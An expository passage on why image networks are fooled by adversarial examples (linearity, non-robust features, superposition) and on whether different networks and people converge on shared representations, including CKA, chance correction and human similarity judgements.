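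*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) traced the effect to simple addition. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, s = w·x, then adding a change η to the image changes the score by w·η. GoogLeNet's input has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file records each value in steps of 1/255. An attacker can raise a value by one step wherever its weight is positive and lower it by one step wherever its weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score up. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score rises by

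150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

After the softmax, a gain of 5.9 makes the category about 365 times more probable relative to any category whose score stayed the same.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because they mostly cancel. If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down, and all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the score is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. A network can therefore be accurate on noisy photographs and still be easy to fool with deliberately chosen changes.

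This arithmetic shows how small changes can add up wherever a network computes a weighted sum, but it doesn't fully explain adversarial images, because a deep network isn't one large weighted sum. Rectification makes the network linear only in pieces, with a new piece wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a photograph and its adversarial version lie on the same piece, as the simple explanation assumes. They didn't, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction.

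Some attacks are visible. Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), describes a face-recognition network that identified a woman as a male colleague 88% of the time when she wore glasses with a printed pattern. He also reports that an image made to fool one network often gets the same wrong label from networks with different weights and training data. This is hard to explain if each network has only memorised accidents of its own training set.

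### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial images to "non-robust features", which predict the category well but are brittle and make no sense to people. On this explanation, a network that relies on them is using real evidence about the category. "Non-robust patterns" is a clearer name for them here, because they are patterns in the images and not parts of the network.

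In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled images, then altered images until it misclassified them. They trained a second network only on the altered images, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. To people, these labels looked wrong; a picture that plainly showed a horse might be labelled "ship". Yet when the second network was tested on ordinary images, it labelled many of them correctly. The visible horses and ships could not have taught it the correct labels, so the useful information must have been in the alterations.

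In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks and used its last layer's activations to construct new images without the non-robust patterns. Networks trained on these images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, as one would expect if the missing patterns had been useful.

Eric Wallace objected that the first experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so correct information could still reach the second network. According to Buckner, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust patterns could have carried the information. The reply is convincing on that point, but it leaves open whether the patterns belong to horses and ships or come from the way the images were collected, since a pattern left by the collection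 process would also help on test images from the same source. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes, as its title indicates, that the patterns are real and useful.

### Whether people can read the images

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) challenges the claim that people can't make sense of such patterns. Zhou and Firestone asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given to an image. Many of the images were fooling images, nonsense patterns that a network confidently labels, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with a misleading surface texture.

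Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants matched the network.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
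| Fooling image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling image: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: choose one of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can differ greatly. In the task with 48 labels, two matches in 48 images were enough to count as above chance, and half of the participants with a single match counted as well. By that method, about 45% of participants guessing at random would have been counted as agreeing with the network. Of the 335 people who did the two versions of this task, none matched the network on even half of the images.

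Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from superficial properties such as colour. One image, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. When the other options were random, people chose the network's label for such images 49.8% of the time, where chance was 25%. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the other options shared the visible property, as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp do. The network had been over 99% confident with all 1,000 categories available. For newly generated images of static, agreement was at chance.

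People can therefore see some of what networks respond to in fooling images, but usually not enough to identify the network's answer. Neither group tested invisible changes like the one to the panda. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that image, but they attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both readable and unreadable images, and that other attacks work through plainly visible changes in colour or pose. Eyesight may well explain the panda case, but their reply is a good reason not to use it to explain every difference between people and networks.

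Zhou and Firestone also question whether the network's answer to a fooling image is a mistake. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one, but a classifier has to pick a category and can't indicate the difference. If "bagel" means "more like a bagel than like anything else on the list", the label may be true of a golden blob. This argument doesn't apply to an image of a cow that has been invisibly altered and that a network labels "horse", because it looks no more like a horse than before.

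### Interference between overlapping directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the weakness to overlap between the directions in which the network stores its features. Suppose the horse direction overlaps by 0.03 with each of 400 other directions, and later layers ignore any horse reading below 0.5. In an ordinary photograph, perhaps ten of the 400 features are active at strength 1, which adds 0.3 to the horse reading and has no effect. An attacker who raises all 400 by only 0.1 adds 400 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 1.2, well above the cut-off. The attacker can do the same at every layer. This would explain why the alterations look like noise, since they activate hundreds of features whose only connection to horses is that their directions overlap with the horse direction.

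Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 units. The networks that packed in more features, and so had more superposition, were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial images to the training data, made the networks more robust and also reduced the superposition. Superposition and vulnerability to attack therefore seem to affect each other in these toy networks.

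The evidence from ResNet-18, a real image network, is less direct because nobody can yet adjust its superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately than those of the ordinary version at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. However, robust training might make activations vary in simpler ways, which would help an autoencoder whether or not the directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active sparse features from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128.

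Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, worked out which attacks the theory predicts. The most effective small change adjusts each input in proportion to

dᵢ · (d_target − d_original)

where dᵢ is the input's direction and the other two are the directions of the wrong and the right category. In toy networks, attacks found by optimisation pointed almost exactly this way, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a layer had as many units as there were categories, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

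The theory also explains why some attacks work on several networks. When the inputs in the training data were uncorrelated, networks with different random initializations arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% of attacks carried over.

Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output in vision transformers trained on small pictures in ten categories. An attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as the overlaps between features predicted. Across categories other than the original and the target, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so interference can't be the whole cause. The researchers claim only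 that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

This account may be compatible with non-robust patterns. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop the features for these patterns, leaving fewer features to pack into the same space. Elimadi built data with 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones, treating the weak ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained toy network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels.

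The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the strong inputs were 30 times larger and the size of the attack depended on the average input. By a rough calculation from Elimadi's settings, the permitted change was at least five times the size of an active weak input. An attack could therefore swamp the weak inputs, so a network trained to resist it gained little from keeping them. It is still unknown whether real networks lose features for the same reason.

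### Error, unseen pattern or no fact

A daylight photograph of a cow can be altered so slightly that nobody can tell, yet a horse feature fires and the network labels the image "horse". The label is wrong because people decided what "horse" means, but it is harder to determine what the feature itself represents.

On one reading, the feature represents horses, and its response to the altered cow is an error. Evidence of interference would support this reading, because the response would then be only a side effect. Adversarial training can test it further. If the trained feature still fires for horses but not for altered cows, the link to horses can survive without the link to altered cows. That is half of what Fodor's theory requires of an error. If the feature disappears, as the weak features did in Elimadi's toy network, it was probably responding to something fragile.

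A feature that responds to an adversarial image may represent a pattern that people can't see. If so, the alteration put that pattern into the photograph, and the feature is responding correctly even though the label is false. Buckner takes this possibility seriously, noting that some animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. He also cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Quine suggested that people find "green" more natural because evolution shaped their senses to track useful properties, but he expected mature science to outgrow that sense of similarity. A pattern therefore can't be dismissed just because it seems unnatural to people.

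Evidence for a pattern that people cannot see would be stronger if the pattern predicted horses in photographs from new sources, and if networks with very different designs and training also relied on it. Even then, as with a unit that responds to a source tag, the content could be horses on Millikan's theory, but would more likely be the pattern on Neander's. If the reading is correct, then, as Ilyas and colleagues pointed out, no explanation of such a network can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people.

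Buckner proposes that some non-robust patterns are artefacts, systematic products of the interaction between an instrument and the world. A passing train's horn seems to change pitch although it doesn't, and someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to measure speed. Similarly, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height, so in a heartbeat recording it could help someone time the beats but mislead someone who needs the voltage.

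An artefact can therefore carry information without being a pattern in the original scene. Interference from superposition fits this description well, although Buckner wrote before these experiments. If the interference only disrupts later layers, the horse feature's response to the altered cow is an error. But if the network learned during training to use a regular side effect, as a weather forecaster uses Doppler shifts, the side effect could acquire a function of its own. Ablating it and measuring accuracy on ordinary photographs would help distinguish these cases.

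To identify artefacts, Buckner recommends classifying non-robust patterns and finding out which network designs produce each kind. In an early classification, Gabriel Goh distinguished "ensembles", in which many weak patterns combine into a useful and robust one, from "containments", which mix a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. Buckner would keep ensembles and treat containments as unwanted artefacts, since a better pattern is always available. Like Räz, he suggests checking whether many different methods agree. These methods must differ substantially, because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on similarly correlated data can develop the same interference.

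There may also be no fact about what the feature represents. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in the right combinations. Training rewards the network's answers, so individual components need not match simple categories. This reading would be more plausible if networks that agree on ordinary photographs responded differently to the altered cow depending on their random starts, and if neither training history nor later use favoured one description of the feature. The feature could still have a definite content for ordinary photographs, with "horse" a clearly better description than "car", even if there were no fact about whether it covers altered cows.

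## Whether different networks and people arrive at the same representations

Networks that start from different random weights and learn from different images may still all represent horses as similar to zebras and unlike fire engines. Some researchers take this as a sign that the networks have found the structure of the world, much as we believe independent witnesses whose stories match. The argument works only if the networks actually agree and only the world's structure explains their agreement.

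### Measuring agreement

Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the seventh unit of one has no special connection to the seventh unit of the other. They compare how the networks arrange the same images. For each network, they compute a table called a kernel, in which the entry for images i and j is the product of their activation vectors:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Rotating the activation space leaves this table unchanged, so two networks can have the same kernel even if none of their units match.

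Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. After shifting each network's vectors so that they average zero, it computes

CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² · Σ K_B²)

where the sums run over all pairs of images. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale. Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the table. It finds the k images closest to each image in both networks and reports the average share that the two lists have in common.

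The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two layers have one unit each, with these activations:

| | Horse | Zebra | Fire engine | Lorry | Daisy | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With k = 1, the overlap is perfect, since the horse's nearest neighbour is the zebra in both networks and the other pairs match too. But CKA is only 0.25, because the vehicles lie between the animals and the flowers in A, while the flowers lie in the middle in B.

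Some overlap also occurs by chance. With 101 images, each image has 100 possible neighbours. If each network lists ten of them and the networks are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a 10 in 100 chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is 0.1. A score of 0.15 therefore means an average of 1.5 shared neighbours per image, compared with 1 by chance. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n images. With ten neighbours and 1,024 images, it falls to about 0.01, so a score of 0.15 would be about 15 times the chance level.

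### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event.

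"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 vision models and finds that those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed more about which images are neighbours than weaker ones did. It also cites experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple learned connection, and the combined network still worked. In another test, vision models were given images from Wikipedia and language models were given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

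The overlap in this test reached only 0.16. That is well above chance for ten neighbours and about a thousand pairs, but more than eight of every ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

They offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Certain networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together and observations that don't. In an idealised case, such a network ends up with the kernel

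f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If horses appear 10% of the time and saddles 5%, they would coincide 0.5% of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 2% of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The pictures then coincide exactly as often as the descriptions, so a vision network and a language network learn the same kernel.

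This assumption is very strong. Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions increased the agreement. The assumption also rules out the distality problem from the start. If no two events ever produce the same picture, a live horse never looks exactly like a plastic one, so it hardly matters whether a network represents the animal or its image.

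### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. For two unrelated networks, CKA is roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary, divided by the number of images. With 1,024 images, that gives about 0.1 for 100 directions and 0.4 for 400. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600.

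The correction shuffles the pairs, so that captions no longer belong to their images, and repeats the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

s′ = max[0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)]

In the example with 101 images, if τ were 0.12, an overlap of 0.15 would become 0.03. The agreement would be unlikely to be due to chance, but it would be very small.

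Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the networks agreed more on which images were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods. Networks A and B in the table would satisfy it perfectly. Gröger and colleagues describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that matched in every distance would also share their neighbourhoods.

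### Which relations converge

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap covers only nearby images and depends only on which images are related, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on distances. To separate these differences, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the images. They measured agreement between two networks by how many links their trees shared, whatever the lengths. This agreement remained after the correction and generally grew with the networks' size. When they also required the distances to match, agreement fell for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that networks converge on global relations as well as local ones, but much less on distances.

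The six pictures show a weakness in this evidence. Both networks' trees link horse to zebra, fire engine to lorry, and daisy to rose. A's tree also links zebra to fire engine and lorry to daisy, while B's links zebra to daisy and rose to fire engine. Three of the five links match, for a score of 0.6, even though the networks arrange the three groups differently. The matching links all join nearest neighbours, so the score repeats the neighbour-overlap result.

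*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in real networks. In its pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the links that the trees shared were between nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but didn't clearly increase with model size.

Their main criticism is that the correction can reverse the trend with model size. Suppose the best CKA score is 0.30 for a small language model and 0.40 for a large one, while τ is 0.10 for the small model and 0.35 for the large one. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.08, so the large model now scores lower. The threshold can rise this fast because the layers whose vectors vary in the most directions tend to set it, and these may not be the layers with the best real match. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between score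 and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction. So the loss of global agreement may be a product of the method, and whether networks converge globally is still an open question.

Shi and colleagues also reply to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which found that neighbour overlap collapses in much larger collections. Among a thousand varied photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a horse photograph might include almost any other horse. Among a million, they might all show brown horses in profile at dusk, and a caption is unlikely to record such details. The overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale. This is compatible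 with the idea that vision and language models share only coarse structure, since the finer comparison fails.

Different distances don't always mean that networks disagree about what resembles what. In an idealised case that Shi and colleagues analyse, two training objectives lead to squared distances D and

D′ = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 1.26 and 1.96. Every image keeps the same neighbours, but CKA falls. In another simple model, the random starting weights affect the final distances however much data the network sees, unless the training procedure penalises large weights. Several of these predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the models' assumptions. Still, the results give a reason not to read a layer's exact distances as facts about the world.

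### Other sources of agreement

Even real agreement between networks may come from their shared design rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so design evidently accounts for much of the similarity. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't remove this effect, because untrained networks of similar design also respond alike to the same input. Shared design is a less convincing explanation for a match between images and captions, which have hardly anything in common before a network processes them.

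People are the more obvious common source of those matches, since they took the photographs and wrote the captions. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models across three kinds of data and finds that their representations converge towards language. It suggests that networks are approaching the structure that language imposes on experience. Each model learned from only one kind of data, which limits the direct influence of text, but people still chose what to photograph.

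Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether networks also use their representations in similar ways. For each word or image category, they found the direction in a layer that most increases its score in the output. They then fitted a rotation from a language model's directions to those of vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's photographs and labels. They fitted it on fewer than 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a rotated direction to the image network raised the score for the corresponding category above almost all others, and the method also worked in reverse.

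A rotation preserves angles, so this success means the two networks arrange their categories similarly. People chose ImageNet's categories, but the labels don't indicate that a horse is more like a zebra than like a lorry, so the image network must have learned that from the photographs. The test is also stronger than a comparison of kernels because it changes the networks' outputs.

### Whether agreement fixes content

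Landau and Keren argue that no amount of agreement between networks determines what they represent. Two copies of the network with the horse unit have identical kernels and neighbours, and in both the unit also fires for cows at night. The scores would be the same whether the units represent horses, "horse or cow at night" or a pattern of pixels. Landau and Keren do not object to a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to the further step that Huh and colleagues suggest by comparing the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories increasingly reveal the world's structure. That step needs an account of content, which the hypothesis lacks.

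They also present the Aristotelian critique as a practical case of the disjunction problem, which seems mistaken. Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity between networks, whereas the disjunction problem concerns a unit that correlates with more than one property. Even a perfect correction would not resolve the case of the cows at night.

A defender of structural resemblance can reply that content belongs to a layer's whole arrangement, not to individual units. An arrangement of thousands of categories would match almost nothing except those categories.

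Network A shows a limit of this reply. Reversing its arrangement, by swapping horse with rose, zebra with daisy and fire engine with lorry, preserves every distance, so the distances can't determine which end stands for animals. One end does because photographs of horses produce the activation there, which is why Gallistel required information to flow from the thing represented. A richer arrangement is unlikely to have such a symmetry. Murphy and Brostow's experiment also suggests that the networks use the arrangement, which is part of Gallistel's other condition.

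The cows at night are a harder case for the structural theorist, who needs a reason to say that two networks have misplaced them if both put them among the horses. Cows at night resemble horses in outline but not in ancestry, so the arrangement could be an accurate map of outline or an inaccurate map of ancestry. The network's task or history has to determine which relation counts. Landau and Keren are therefore right that agreement doesn't determine content, though it helps rule out candidates. For example, an arrangement that puts horses beside zebras and far from brown sofas is a poor map of similarity in colour. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the activations do in particular tasks, and the structural theorist needs the same evidence.

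### Comparing networks with people

Human judgments offer an independent standard for which things belong together. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses the odd-one-out task, in which participants see three images and choose the one that fits least well with the others. A network's answer is the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar activation vectors. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

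The images came from clearly different categories, from within one category, or from both sides of a category's boundary. These are the percentages of answers that matched the majority of people, before and after the researchers trained the networks on human judgements:

| Comparison | Agreement among people | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
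| Within one category | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| Across a category boundary | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 | Up to 93.2 |

Networks can score higher than people agree with one another because the majority's answer is more predictable than any one person's.

The weakest network was barely better than chance at comparing different categories. A standard vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. A classifier only has to separate lizards from plants, and training on its labels doesn't push lizards nearer to dogs. This resembles the Aristotelian picture in that the neighbourhoods are reasonable but the overall arrangement is questionable, although most of the networks also matched people poorly within categories.

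To change how networks arrange images, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one network to imitate a small set of human similarity judgements. They used it to generate a much larger set for ImageNet photographs and trained other networks on that set. The networks' representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. The networks also became more like one another, which matters for the argument from agreement because people's judgements caused this convergence. If captions and labels have a similar effect in ordinary training, networks agree partly because they were trained on people's judgements.

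Comparisons with people give different results. Huh and colleagues count the edge-like filters common to networks and brains as evidence of convergence. But *MAME*, a study of how people and networks perceive altered images, found that the two agreed on high-level features and differed in low-level processing. This may be because ResNet-50's first filters cover only 7 by 7 pixels and so miss coarse patterns. The layer that best matches people also varies between networks. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images with text did so in their middle layers.

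A match with people is mainly evidence about people, since they supply the standard. It can also be indirect evidence about the world if human similarity judgements track real differences. Lizards, for example, have more in common with dogs than with leaves, regardless of how people judge them. The human-trained networks also did better on other tests. When they had only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of difficult photographs. An arbitrary human preference would probably not have helped on so many tests. But most of these tests use categories that people defined, so part of the gain may come from learning how people divide things up. A test whose outcome people don't decide, such as predicting which animals can catch the same disease, would provide better evidence about the world.

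### Monkey neurons described in words

A match with monkeys' brains can't come from language in the same way, because monkeys don't read captions. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, the first area of the macaque visual cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. For each neuron, they used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict the neuron's response to an image, to find the 15 ImageNet photographs predicted to excite it most and the 15 predicted to excite it least. A language model captioned these photographs and summarised the captions into a description of what the neuron responds to. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

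For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the new pictures produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images did. Randomly chosen photographs did so for only about 10% of neurons. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because very simple patterns are hard to describe in words.

This is a stricter test than naming a unit after the photographs that activate it most, because images generated from the description have to produce the predicted response. It still doesn't show that the neuron responds only to what the description mentions. Lad and colleagues tested the images on the twin, not on living monkeys, so some of the preferences may exist only in the twin.

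They also compared how neural activity, an image network (DINOv3) and a language model arrange the same images. The arrangements partly matched, and the image network's was closer to the neurons' than the language model's was. Neither the monkeys nor DINOv3 needed captions to form their arrangements, so this result suggests more strongly than the descriptions did that the agreement doesn't depend on human words. But monkeys and people inherited their visual systems from common ancestors, and people took the photographs, so an animal whose eyes evolved separately, such as an octopus, would provide a more independent test.
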